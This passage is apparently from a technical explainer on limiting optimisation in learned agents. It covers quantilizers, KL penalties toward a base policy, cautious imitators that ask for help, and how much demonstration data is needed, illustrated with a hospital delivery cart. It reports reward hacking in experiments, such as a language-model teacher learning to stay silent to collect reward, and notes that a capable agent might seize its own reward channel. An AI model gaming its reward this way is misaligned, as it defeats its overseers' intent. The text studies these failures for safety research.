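*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) tested a version without a demonstrator. The agent explored a small grid, then picked a random tile whose observed reward was above a threshold and stayed there. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and empty tiles worth 0.1.

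Q-learning, a standard reward-seeking method, spent nearly all its time on the false tile. It observed an average reward of about 0.92 but actually earned between 0.01 and 0.03. With four goal tiles, the quantilizing agent earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. Randomness alone was not enough, since a softmax agent, which chooses randomly but favours better actions, earned at most 0.11.

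With one goal tile, choosing between that tile and the false one with equal probability should earn about 0.45. The agent earned 0.38 at the lowest threshold and 0.05 at the highest, although all three thresholds admit the same two tiles. The gap presumably comes from how the agent learned or moved, so an implementation can fall far short of the definition.

Carey's experiments used human demonstrations on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately poor score. In Mountain Car, the score rewarded being far to the right instead of finishing quickly. In Hopper, it rewarded leaning forward instead of moving forward. In Video Pinball, it was the ordinary game score, which players can inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey ranked whole recorded episodes by score and trained a clone on the best fraction.

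The quantilizers beat the reward-maximising agents on true performance in all three tasks. In Hopper, q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, while larger fractions made little difference. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. A shortage of data may explain the weak result there, since the best 1% of 380 recorded games is about four games.

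These are small tests, and quantilizers have had little practical use since. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in December 2024, describes them as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. In a discussion at Forethought, a researcher who worked on a related proposal for risk-averse AI called training a quantilizer an open problem. Drawing several plans and keeping the best avoids the training problem, but the extra draws take more computation and the designer still has to trust the base policy.

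### Objections

It is hard to choose q well. If q is too large, the cart mostly carries out mediocre plans, and if it is too small, the top fraction may consist mostly of exploits. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, suggests deriving q from a bound on how reliable the score is, so that the agent optimises less when the score is less reliable. No choice of q helps if every high-scoring plan is harmful. The expected cost is still at most 1/q times the base policy's, but the hospital would do better to imitate the porters or fix the score.

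Everitt and colleagues point out that choosing randomly among high-scoring policies can fail. If one faulty state gives a high reward and there are many ways to reach it, most of the best policies may exploit that state. They propose sampling policies that collect their rewards in different places, though they consider their general algorithm unsuitable for practical use. Using a demonstrator's base policy is another way to address the problem, because it weights plans by how likely a porter is to follow them. Plans that involve parking in the lift then get little total weight if porters almost never follow any of them, however many such plans there are.

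Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, doubts that quantilizing adds much to a generative model that already imitates people. A smaller q makes the output more capable, but also less typical of the behaviour that made the model seem safe. A language model sampled often enough might imitate an unusually able biologist, or a deceptive AI posing as one. The gain also takes many samples, because selecting the best of 1/q samples provides only log₂(1/q) bits of optimisation. Ten samples give about 3.3 bits, and a thousand give about ten.

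A commenter on Jermyn's post argues that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximisers, and that nobody expects them to be safer than the model they sample from. That seems right, and it limits their use to tasks where a modest improvement on the demonstrator is enough. The commenter also suggests training a second model on the selected samples to reduce the computation needed at run time, and considers an unsafe base policy a bigger danger than the selection.

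### When the base policy is a guess

At the shut fire door, the base policy is a guess about what the porters would do. The bound still holds relative to that guess, but the hospital wants a bound relative to the porters. Suppose the porters would never push against the door, and the network gives pushing a probability of 2%. If pushing has the best score, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 raises that probability to 0.02/0.05 = 40%.

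The general rule follows from the same short proof. Let β be the porters' true policy, ε the share of probability that the guess puts on the wrong options, and C the largest possible cost. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\beta}[c] + \varepsilon C}{q}.$$

Selection therefore multiplies both the network's errors and the porters' own mistakes by up to 1/q. The designer can estimate ε at the pharmacy junction by testing the network on passes left out of its training, but there are no passes to test it on at the door. Carey lists a related weakness even for ordinary use, that the agent learns from samples of the base distribution and never has the distribution itself.

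Ranking the actions can make the wrong one more likely to be chosen. Porters would avoid pushing the door for reasons that a score based on minutes doesn't include, and a model trained without examples of the door shut may predict that driving straight on is fastest. The same gap in the data then gives the wrong action too much probability and puts it at the top of the ranking. If the network has drifted to the overall frequencies in the record, it gives "drive on" a probability of 0.7. With that action ranked first, any quantilizer with q at or below 0.7 will choose it every time.

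Using only the recorded runs doesn't solve this. The cart could draw one of the ten fastest of the 100 deliveries and repeat it, but all of those runs pass through an open door.

The designer can set q = 1 whenever the state is unfamiliar, which at least stops the selection from adding to the error. In the first example, the probability of pushing the door then stays at 2%. In the second, the cart still drives on with probability 0.7, so it also needs a way to recognise the unfamiliar state and something safer to do there than follow the guess.

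## Penalising distance from a base policy

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any action can become than it was under the base policy. A KL penalty is a more common way to keep an agent near that policy. It subtracts from the agent's reward an amount that grows with the agent's distance from the base policy. Developers often train language models this way, although some recent training methods leave the penalty out. The penalty is a strong safeguard if the base policy gives almost no probability to actions the demonstrator would never take. At the shut fire door, a base policy that has only learned to predict the porters can't give those actions such low probability.

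### The objective and its solution

Training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

From here on, β is the weight of the penalty, as in most work on this method, and π_d is the porters' true policy. A large β keeps the agent close to the base policy π₀, and β = 0 leaves only the reward. The best policy is the base policy with each action reweighted by its reward:

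$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

Dymetman (2026) gives a short proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* by rewriting the objective as J(π) = β(log Z − KL(π‖π*)). A KL divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise, so J is highest at π = π*.

At the pharmacy junction, turning left saves four minutes. With β = 1, the odds of turning left rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which raises the probability from 10% to 86%. With β = 4, the probability rises only to 23%.

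The probability of a rare action can rise much further. Suppose an action has a base probability of 0.0001 and earns a reward 1 higher than every other action, and β = 0.1. Its weight becomes 0.0001 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2.20, while the other actions keep a total weight of 0.9999, so the agent takes it with probability 2.20/3.20, or about 69%. This probability changes abruptly with β, from 1.5% at β = 0.2 to 99.998% at β = 0.05. A designer who tunes β on ordinary rewards could cross that range without noticing.

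The action is now almost 6,900 times as likely as before, an increase a quantilizer could produce only with q below about 0.00015. Yet the agent's KL divergence from the base policy is just 5.7 nats. An agent that always takes an action of base probability p has a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats, so choosing an action a million times rarer adds only about 14 nats.

A distance penalty is unnecessary if the reward is right. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) therefore puts the caution into the reward, by training a reward model to give deliberately low estimates. The paper reports that policies trained on this model did better without a KL penalty than with one, even though they moved a long way from the base policy. Policies trained on the ordinary reward model still needed the penalty. The approach moves the problem to the reward model, which would have to give a low score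 to driving at a shut door that no rater has ever seen.

### What a careful predictor cannot rule out

If the base policy were the porters' actual behaviour, the cart would receive an infinite penalty for any action they never take. But the cart has only a predictor of that behaviour. Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal predictor makes a poor base policy in a novel situation, because it should be uncertain there and a reward-seeking agent can exploit that uncertainty.

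Their ideal predictor is Bayesian. It averages the predictions of many candidate models of the porters, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Suppose three candidates remain after the 100 runs, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their predictions are almost identical in recorded states but differ at the shut door.

| Action at the shut door | Model A (0.6) | Model B (0.3) | Model C (0.1) | Weighted average | Minimum |
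|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.2 |
| Back up | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Drive on | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average assigns a probability of 8% to driving on. That is a sensible prediction, since the evidence doesn't exclude model C. But if driving on scores 1 more than the alternatives and β = 0.1, the agent drives on with probability 99.95%.

The other half of the argument is that a good predictor follows Occam's razor and gives simple candidates more weight. "Behave like a porter until something new happens, then maximise the reward" is fairly simple, because a short program can describe it. So the predictor should be especially unlikely to rule out reward-seeking in a new situation, and the agent can seek reward there with only a small KL penalty.

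Cohen and colleagues make this precise with *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised predictor that considers every computable model and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Let ξ be this predictor, h the history so far, and E an event that happens now for the first time. Let U be the agent's utility function over the rest of its life, V* the highest expected utility it could get, and v any value below V*. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program for x. Theorem 1 then states that some policy π has an expected utility above v and satisfies

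$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) < \frac{d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h))}{\log 2}.$$

After any unprecedented event that is simple to describe, some policy gets nearly the maximum utility while staying within a small total KL divergence of the predictor. This total covers the rest of the agent's life, whatever the agent observes. The constant d doesn't depend on the event, the time or the length of that life, and the limit on divergence doesn't depend on how safely the demonstrator behaved.

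The proof takes any program that models the porters and builds a second one from it. The second program behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. If the extra code is Δ bits long, the second program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Data seen before E can't change that ratio, because the two programs make the same predictions until then. Summed over all programs, at least 2^−Δ of the predictor's weight is therefore on the reward-seeking policy once E happens. The penalty for following that policy is at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, which is a tighter bound than the theorem's.

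How worrying this is depends on the size of Δ. Cohen and colleagues describe d as small, covering the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. If everything together came to 1,000 bits, the divergence from the base policy could be as high as 693 nats, far more than anyone would allow for a single delivery. But the agent needs to diverge this much only once, and an allowance per decision accumulates. A cart allowed 0.01 nats for each of 1,000 decisions a day would accumulate 693 nats in about 70 days. It could copy the base policy until then and use the whole allowance after the next new event, so a safe limit has to cover the total divergence over the agent's lifetime.

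The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but ordinary training might not find it. The policy is dangerous only if near-maximal utility requires dangerous behaviour. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible for a very capable agent that could take control of its own reward, but it would not be true of a cart whose worst option is to wait in a lift.

### Two small distances can hide an infinite one

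A designer might hope that if the agent is close to the predictor, and the predictor is close to the porters, the agent must be close to the porters. KL divergence doesn't work like that, because it has no triangle inequality. For any ε > 0, it is possible that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_d\,\|\,\pi_0) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_d) = \infty.$$

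The earlier base policy pushes the fire door 2% of the time, although the porters never do. The porters' divergence from the base policy is −log 0.98, or about 0.02 nats. An agent that copies the base policy exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the porters, because it sometimes does what they never do. Training a predictor makes the porters' divergence from the predictor small, but the designer needs the agent's divergence from the porters to be small, which the training objective doesn't guarantee.

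Other measures of distance can be worse. A limit on *total variation* caps how much probability the agent may move from some actions to others, like the 20 percentage points in the earlier junction example. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only the actions that maximise the flawed reward gain probability, even if the base policy copies the demonstrator perfectly. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions to which the base policy gives zero probability.

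### Why more demonstrations help so slowly

The amount of training data doesn't appear in Theorem 1, but more data raises K(E) indirectly, because the simplest events happen early and only more complex ones are left to count as new. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, so it eventually falls below even the logarithm of the logarithm of the time elapsed.

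This is because reaching a particular time step is an event, and even a very large time step can have a very short description, such as "step 10 to the power of 100". However many demonstrations the hospital collects, there will always be a later time step that is easy to describe.

An event can be unprecedented in this sense without being an unseen state. The cart's ten-thousandth delivery may look like every other delivery, so a test that compares camera images with the record would not flag it. The theorem applies to a predictor that receives the entire history, whereas the cart's policy receives only the current state and cannot distinguish the ten-thousandth delivery from the first. Limiting an agent's memory and its access to a clock may therefore remove some of these triggers, but it would not help with the fire door.

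### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real language model. Their agent wrote the teacher's half of a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, which had learned only to predict text, wrote the student's half and also served as the agent's base policy. A smaller model rewarded the agent from 0 to 1 for how positive each student reply sounded. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write.

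The usual method applies a fixed penalty per token, but the researchers couldn't find a setting that worked. Either the agent never learned anything, or it found a high-scoring strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty. They instead designed the agent so that its total KL divergence from the base policy over a conversation could not exceed a fixed budget. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10, though the researchers discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

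With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to leave the teacher's lines blank. The student then replied with blank lines too, and each blank reply counts as neutral, which reliably earns a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few blank lines. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more blank lines, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more reward, into the 256 tokens. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of it trying to get blank replies and only partly succeeded.

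Cohen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from a different developer, to compare pairs of transcripts. It rated the base model's transcripts better than the 10-nat agents' in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agents' in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat agents' transcripts better than the 20-nat agents' in 82.3%. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total budget fixed, the share of blank lines stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, even though the divergence per token had halved.

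A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base policy would do only once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a nervous student with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the predictor but further than that from the people the predictor had learned to predict. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Web text contains transcripts with missing lines and badly copied pages, so some of the probability Mixtral gives to silence may reflect its training data rather than caution in unfamiliar situations.

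The experiment confirms that a reward-seeking agent can push a predictor into a simple, inhuman pattern with little KL divergence from the base policy. It doesn't confirm that reward-seeking itself is simple, since silence would be a simple pattern whatever the reward. It also doesn't test the theorem's trigger, a new event, because the agent went silent in an ordinary conversation. Mixtral also isn't an explicit Bayesian predictor, and Cohen and colleagues consider both the model and their training too weak to show the full failure.

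The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* makes a related point, based on intuition, that the penalty mostly keeps sentences sounding natural and hardly restricts long-term plans, so a model could exploit its reward while writing fluent paragraphs. One reader of Cohen and colleagues suggested that a short summary of the agent's actions might still reveal strange behaviour that had a low KL penalty, though nobody in that discussion had tested this.

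### A base policy that asks when its models disagree

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit and replacing the predictor with an imitator designed to underestimate the probability of every action. The imitator comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022).

The imitator ranks its candidate models by their current weights w₁, w₂ and so on. It keeps the nth candidate if

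$$w_n \ge \alpha\,(w_1 + \dots + w_n),$$

where α is a small threshold that the designer picks. For each action it then takes the lowest probability that any of the kept candidates gives:

$$\nu_\alpha(a \mid h) = \min_{\nu \in \text{kept}} \nu(a \mid h).$$

These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

With α = 0.05, all three candidates remain at the fire door. The minimum column of the table is 0.2 for waiting and zero for everything else, so the cart waits with probability 0.2 and asks a porter with probability 0.8. It never drives on, because model A assigns that zero probability. At the pharmacy junction, where the candidates nearly agree, it would seldom ask. With α = 0.2, model C is excluded, and the cart waits with probability 0.3, backs up with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.6. If model C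 was the correct one, the cart may now back up where the porters never would have.

The guarantee therefore depends on keeping the true policy among the candidates. Let w(π_d) be the weight the imitator gave the true policy before seeing any data. With probability at least 1 − α/w(π_d), the true policy stays among the candidates forever. If its starting weight was one in a million and the designer accepts a 1% risk of losing the true policy, α can be at most 10⁻⁸.

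As long as the true policy stays in, the minimum can't exceed the porters' own probability for any action, so KL(π‖ν_α) ≥ KL(π‖π_d) for every policy π. It follows that for any budget b,

$$\{\pi : \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha) \le b\} \;\subseteq\; \{\pi : \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_d) \le b\}.$$

Every policy that satisfies the limit relative to the imitator also satisfies it relative to the porters. The designer can therefore control the distance to the porters without knowing their policy, despite the missing triangle inequality. An action the porters would never take has probability zero under the imitator, so no finite budget allows it. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

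Disagreement among the candidates also uses up the budget. At the fire door, just waiting uses log(1/0.2), or 1.6 nats. If every action has zero probability under at least one candidate, the imitator gives them all zero probability, and no policy fits any budget. The optimiser must therefore be able to choose none of them and ask for help. Giving interrupted tasks a utility of zero encourages it to act whenever its budget permits.

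An imitator that always asked would be perfectly safe and useless, so the rate of asking matters. Write θ_t for the probability of asking at step t and |A| for the number of possible actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \;\le\; \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi_d)} + 12\right).$$

The cubes of θ_t have a finite sum, so the agent asks less and less often in the long run, though it may never stop. For example, if θ_t fell as 1/√t, the sum would be finite, but the cart would still ask about 2,000 times in its first million decisions.

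The limit is enormous even in a toy example, where an imitator learned to choose restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency. With about half a million candidate models, equal starting weights and α = 10⁻¹⁴, the formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. This is encouraging, but the candidate models included the true demonstrator by design.

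That condition is hard to meet outside toy problems. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda name it as a main weakness, along with the choice of α, since nobody knows the true policy's starting weight. Their theorem on rare events also gives a much weaker guarantee than a quantilizer's factor of 1/q. Events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, but the bound on their probability shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of their original probability.

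The larger obstacle is computation. The full imitator compares a vast or infinite set of programs, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation. A designer could train several networks on the porters' runs and take the minimum of their predictions. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step in the right direction, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse it without a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant hypothesis. Networks trained in the same way may well make the same prediction at the fire door, and then the cart would not ask for help. Other agents that ask for help have their own guarantees, but according to Cohen and colleagues no other has a proof that its probabilities stay below the demonstrator's.

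### What KL penalties lose during training

A KL penalty can also fail to preserve the good parts of the base policy. KL(π‖π₀) is an average over the agent's own actions, so it can stay small when the agent stops taking some of the base policy's actions. If the base policy drives on at the junction with probability 0.9, a cart that always drives on has a divergence of log(1/0.9), or about 0.1 nats, even though it never turns left. The reverse divergence, KL(π₀‖π), is infinite.

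Researchers see this in language models trained on problems whose answers a program can check. The models get better at answering on the first try, but given many tries they sometimes solve fewer problems than the base model did. Dymetman shows that the exact solution, π*, doesn't have this fault. If every answer is either right or wrong, π* approaches the base policy restricted to right answers as β approaches zero, and the right answers keep their relative frequencies. The fault arises when the network can't represent π* exactly and training produces only an approximation.

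Dymetman's toy example has five possible answers, three of them right. One candidate policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the mix of right answers almost intact. Another is right 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single answer. With these numbers, the objective favours the second policy once β falls below about 0.064. Lowering β to get more right answers therefore pushes training towards a policy that mostly repeats one answer.

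Raising β can stop a model from improving. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to its peak, just before its test scores began to fall, then continued with penalty weights from 0.001 to 1. Weights up to 0.1 only delayed the decline. A weight of 1 prevented it, but the model stopped improving. Heavier penalties sharply reduced KL(π‖π₀), but KL(π₀‖π) stayed much larger. Their method adds one correct answer from the earlier model to every group of training samples and adjusts the objective to match. With it, the average mathematics score rose from 40.6 to 45.8 points.

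Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that the loss can occur even without sampling noise or a limited network. They construct a problem in which the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six, so sampling from it repeatedly would find that answer in about six tries. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind many current training methods, raises the average reward throughout but at first makes the best answer exponentially rare, and then takes exponentially many steps to recover it. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because the penalty must be weak for the policy to end up near the optimum, and a weak penalty strongly counteracts the decline only after the best answer has almost vanished.

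Their solution is to use a strong penalty and regularly reset the reference to the latest policy. If training solves each round accurately enough, every policy along the way gives the best answers at least half their original probability on most prompts. However, resets undo the penalty's protection if the designer wants it for safety. After t exact rounds, the policy is proportional to π₀(a)e^{t r(a)/β}, the same as one round with the penalty divided by t. At β = 1, the action with a base probability of 0.01% rises only to 0.03% after one round, but returns to 69% after ten. The designer should therefore keep measuring the distance to the original base policy.

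### Replacing distance with support

Other researchers have focused on the base policy's support, meaning the actions it might plausibly take, instead of distance from it, as in offline learning. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not penalise a language model for concentrating probability on a correct answer. After a wrong answer, training lowers the probability of the tokens the model chose and shifts some of it to the other tokens among the reference model's eight most likely. On 1,000 mathematics problems, those eight included the next token of a reference solution 97.5% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the single most likely token.

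With the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, their method averaged 50.7% on single tries over five benchmarks, compared with 48.7% for training without a penalty and 44.5% for training with a KL penalty. The method also solved slightly more problems than the base model when both had many tries. On a smaller Llama model, though, success over many tries fell from 55.1% before training to 47.1%, almost the same as the 47.0% with a KL penalty, so the method does not reliably prevent this loss.

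In robotics, *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) argues for the support constraints already familiar from offline learning. Xu, Berg and colleagues (2026), in *GSBR*, object that a hard support constraint also forbids improvements just outside the support. They instead penalise an action by its distance from the base policy's support, which they estimate from a finite sample.

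These methods aim to improve on a base policy that is already reliable, and they are a poor safeguard where it isn't. In the fire door example, the weighted average assigns an 8% probability to driving on. A support constraint with a 5% threshold would let the cart drive on every time without penalty, whereas a KL penalty would at least penalise this by 2.5 nats. A penalty on distance from the support would also allow driving on, and would tolerate actions slightly outside the support. Under any of these rules, the cart's behaviour at the door depends on how well the base policy predicts what the porters would do there, and therefore on how well their 100 runs cover such situations.

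## How many demonstrations are enough

A hundred runs may be plenty for a cart that copies the porters but far too few for one that tries to outperform them. The number needed depends on how often the record contains the states and actions that the finished policy will use, which is called *coverage*. Coverage has an exact definition for reward-seeking agents, and for imitators, theorems use it to calculate how many runs are needed. A method from wartime codebreaking estimates how often the porters themselves would meet a state missing from the record.

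### Coverage as a ratio

Let d^π(s, a) be the share of all its decisions in which policy π is in state s and takes action a. Let d^D(s, a) be the same share for whatever process produced the data. The *concentrability coefficient* of π is the largest ratio between them:

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

If the policy uses a pair that the process never produces, the coefficient is infinite. Pairs that neither uses don't count.

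Of the 2,000 recorded decisions, 100 (5%) were made at the pharmacy junction, and 10 (0.5%) were left turns there. A cart that always turns left at the junction has a ratio of 5/0.5 = 10. A cart that copies the porters exactly has a ratio of 1 everywhere. If the porters never turn right at the junction, a cart that does so even once has an infinite ratio.

Jiang and Xie prove that the error in estimating a policy's value from n recorded decisions is at most proportional to √(C_π/n). A policy whose ratio C_π is 10 therefore needs ten times as much data as one whose ratio is 1 for the same guarantee. The proof assumes that the network can represent every target its training produces.

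Counting states and actions instead of whole runs keeps the ratio smaller. An older method, importance sampling, reweights each recorded run by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it. Suppose the data come from a coin toss between two actions at each of 20 decisions. Any particular sequence then appears once in about a million runs, although each single action appears half the time. The ratio is about a million for importance sampling but 2 for a method that learns the values of states, because that method can combine runs that pass through the same state.

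The ratio at the shut fire door depends on why the record doesn't include a shut door. If the door was sometimes shut during the weeks of recording but happened to be open for all 100 runs, the ratio is finite, and more runs would eventually include a shut door. If the door was never shut in those weeks, the ratio is infinite for every policy that will meet it shut, and more runs under the same conditions won't help.

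Assumptions about the value function can relax this requirement. Suppose the time to the ward is a fixed weighted sum of the remaining distance and the number of turns. Runs that vary both are then enough to estimate the time from a place no porter visited. Jiang and Xie give refined coefficients that can stay finite when C_π is infinite. But a shut door may add minutes that neither distance nor turns reflect, so this assumption is likely to fail in exactly the states where the designer needs it.

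### What pessimism saves

An ordinary offline method can pick a policy that the data covers badly because, by chance, its estimated value is too high, as with the right turn at the pharmacy junction. The method's guarantee therefore requires good coverage of every candidate policy. Jiang and Xie illustrate the problem with a choice between three actions, which for the cart could be three lifts that all lead to the ward, with 100 recorded trips in total.

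| Lift | Recorded trips | True average (minutes) | Recorded average | Cautious estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| North | 18 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| South | 80 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| East | 2 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 8.7 |

The cautious estimate adds a margin of 8/√n minutes to the average time over n trips. We can suppose this margin is wide enough that the true average almost certainly lies below the estimate. An ordinary method picks the east lift because its two trips were quick, and the cart then averages 8 minutes. A pessimistic method picks the south lift, which has the lowest cautious estimate, and the cart averages 5 minutes.

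The pessimistic cart doesn't take the north lift, which is a minute faster, but its loss is limited. The south lift's true time is below 5.7 minutes, and the method chose it only because that upper bound is lower than the north lift's 6.1. So the cart can't average more than 6.1 minutes, however bad the east lift is. That limit depends on how well the data cover the north lift, not the east lift.

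The same holds for whole policies. With n recorded decisions, the loss relative to any policy π′ that the designer would like to match is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\max_\pi C_\pi}{n}} \;\text{ for ordinary methods}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi'}}{n}} \;\text{ for pessimistic ones}.$$

The difference can be huge. If every sequence of 20 choices among five actions led to a different state, some policy would have a ratio of at least 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, whatever data the hospital collected. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes requiring data to cover every policy as often too restrictive in practice.

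A designer usually can't calculate C_π, because it depends on how often a policy that has never run would visit each state. Jiang and Xie describe a method that doesn't require C_π. The learner keeps every value function that fits the data well enough and scores each policy by the lowest value any of them gives it. Similarly, the cautious imitator takes the lowest probability among its candidate models.

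### What imitation needs

Copying takes much less data than improving. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, studied single decisions in S different situations, with N decisions in the record. Let C be the coefficient of the best policy. Apart from constants and logarithms, a pessimistic learner's loss is

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N},$$

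and no method can do better in the worst case. Take 20 situations, 2,000 recorded decisions and rewards between 0 and 1. If the demonstrator always takes the best action, C is 1 and the loss is about 0.01. If the demonstrator takes it one time in ten, C is 10 and the first term alone is 0.3. Bringing that term down to 0.01 would take 1.8 million decisions.

These figures ignore the effect of one decision on the next. Rajaraman and colleagues include it for pure imitation. In the worst case, the learner's loss relative to the demonstrator is of order

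$$\frac{|S|\,H^2}{N}.$$

Here |S| is the number of distinct states, H is the number of decisions in a run, and N is now the number of recorded runs. Each decision is worth between 0 and 1, so the loss is at most H. Behaviour cloning achieves this rate when the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. If the demonstrator's actions vary, the guarantee is worse by a factor of log N.

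The factor |S|/N comes from states missing from the record. A state that comes up with probability p is absent from N independent runs with probability (1 − p)^N, so it adds p(1 − p)^N to the chance that the next state is missing. This product is largest when p is about 1/N and never exceeds 0.37/N, so the total over |S| states is at most 0.37|S|/N. A clone of a consistent demonstrator makes no mistakes in recorded states, so all of its loss starts in missing states, where it has to act arbitrarily.

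The factor H² comes from *compounding errors*. Suppose the cart makes a mistake in 1% of its decisions. If each mistake spoiled only one decision, a delivery of 20 decisions would have 0.2 spoiled decisions on average. If the first mistake leaves the cart lost, so that every later decision is spoiled too, the average is about 2. Doubling the delivery to 40 decisions raises this to about 7, nearly four times as much.

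Suppose the hospital simplifies the cart's inputs until only 50 states are possible. To guarantee a loss of at most one decision per delivery, it needs about 0.37 × 50 × 20² = 7,400 runs. With 100 runs, the formula gives a maximum loss of 74 decisions, which guarantees nothing because each delivery has only 20. Real clones often do far better, because mistakes are easier to recover from in most buildings than in the worst case.

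Knowing the dynamics (where each action leads) reduces the worst-case loss to order |S|H^{3/2}/N or better. The cart would need about 4.5 times fewer runs. Rajaraman and colleagues' method copies the demonstrator in every state that appears in half of the runs. In other states, it chooses actions to roughly match how often the demonstrator visited each state and took each action in the other half, so it can correct its course after a mistake. The hospital has a floor plan, but the method would also need a model of how people, beds and doors move. The exact calculation is generally intractable, although an approximate solution still gives a guarantee.

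Letting the learner question the demonstrator during its runs doesn't improve the worst case. In Rajaraman and colleagues' example, any wrong action sends the learner to a dead end where it earns nothing for the rest of the run, like a cart that falls down a stairwell at its first wrong turn. Advice given there doesn't help the learner decide what to do anywhere else. The learner therefore learns most by following the demonstrator at every step, which produces an ordinary demonstration.

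Part of this severity comes from treating every time step separately, so that a learner that sees a junction at step 3 learns nothing about the same junction at step 7. The cart instead uses one network for all steps. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses this case. If the demonstrator is consistent and the network can represent its policy exactly, the loss of ordinary cloning is of order H log|Π|/N, where |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent. Doubling the length of a run then doubles the loss instead of quadrupling it. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss as a share of the total reward did not grow with the length of the run.

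The porters don't fit the conditions of this result well. They don't always take the same action at the junction, and Foster and colleagues show that when demonstrators vary, the loss can again grow with H² unless mistakes can be corrected with little loss. The porters may also hear or remember things the camera doesn't show, in which case no setting of the network can reproduce their policy.

### When corrections help

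The best-known way to use a demonstrator during training is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, the learner runs its current policy, the demonstrator supplies the correct action for each state the learner reached, and the learner adds these pairs to its data and trains again. After several rounds, the data include the states that the learner's mistakes lead to.

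How much this can help depends on the *recoverability* μ, the most reward a single wrong action can lose if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. With a separate rule for each step, *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) puts DAgger's loss at no more than order μ|S|H/N, compared with |S|H²/N for cloning. If a wrong turn loses the cart two decisions' worth of reward, μ is 2 and DAgger needs about a tenth as many runs. In the stairwell example μ is close to 20, so the advantage disappears.

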